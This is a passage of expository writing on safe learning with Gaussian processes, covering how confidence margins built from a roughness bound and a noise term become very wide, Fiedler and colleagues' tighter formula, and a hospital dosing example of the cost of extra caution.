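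The valid margin in their experiment was more than 10 standard deviations wide, because the formula adds the roughness bound of 10 to a term for noise. In the earlier Gaussian process example, the learner measures a cost of −1 with noise of 0.1, and the limit is 0. With a margin of 10 standard deviations, one test isn't enough to confirm that even the tested action is safe. However often the learner repeats the test, it can approve only actions within 0.02 of the tested one, compared with 0.09 for a margin of two standard deviations. If the available settings are 0.1 apart, the learner never moves to a new one.

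Part of this excess comes from old proofs, and researchers have reduced it. Fiedler and colleagues use a formula from a 2012 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori that a computer can evaluate directly from the data, whereas earlier formulas used a worst-case estimate of how much the data could reveal. They report that experiments with a closely related formula gave error bars that were often not much wider than those from the shortcuts. Better formulas still depend on the roughness bound, so a user who doesn't know the real value and enters 50 instead of 10 gets a margin of more than 50 standard deviations.

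For a limit on realised cost, the extra caution can be modest. In the dosing example, the hospital gives a dose of 0.71 instead of 0.79 because it doesn't know that the noise is normal, which reduces the benefit by about 10%. Most of the reduction from the full dose is needed to lower the risk from 16% to 1%.

Wide margins can also reduce safety if they lead engineers to use a shortcut instead. Engineers could tune the shortcut's margin by trial and error, but each failed trial would breach the limit. Fiedler and colleagues therefore argue that comparing a tuned shortcut with a valid margin is unfair, because tuning already means accepting some failures.
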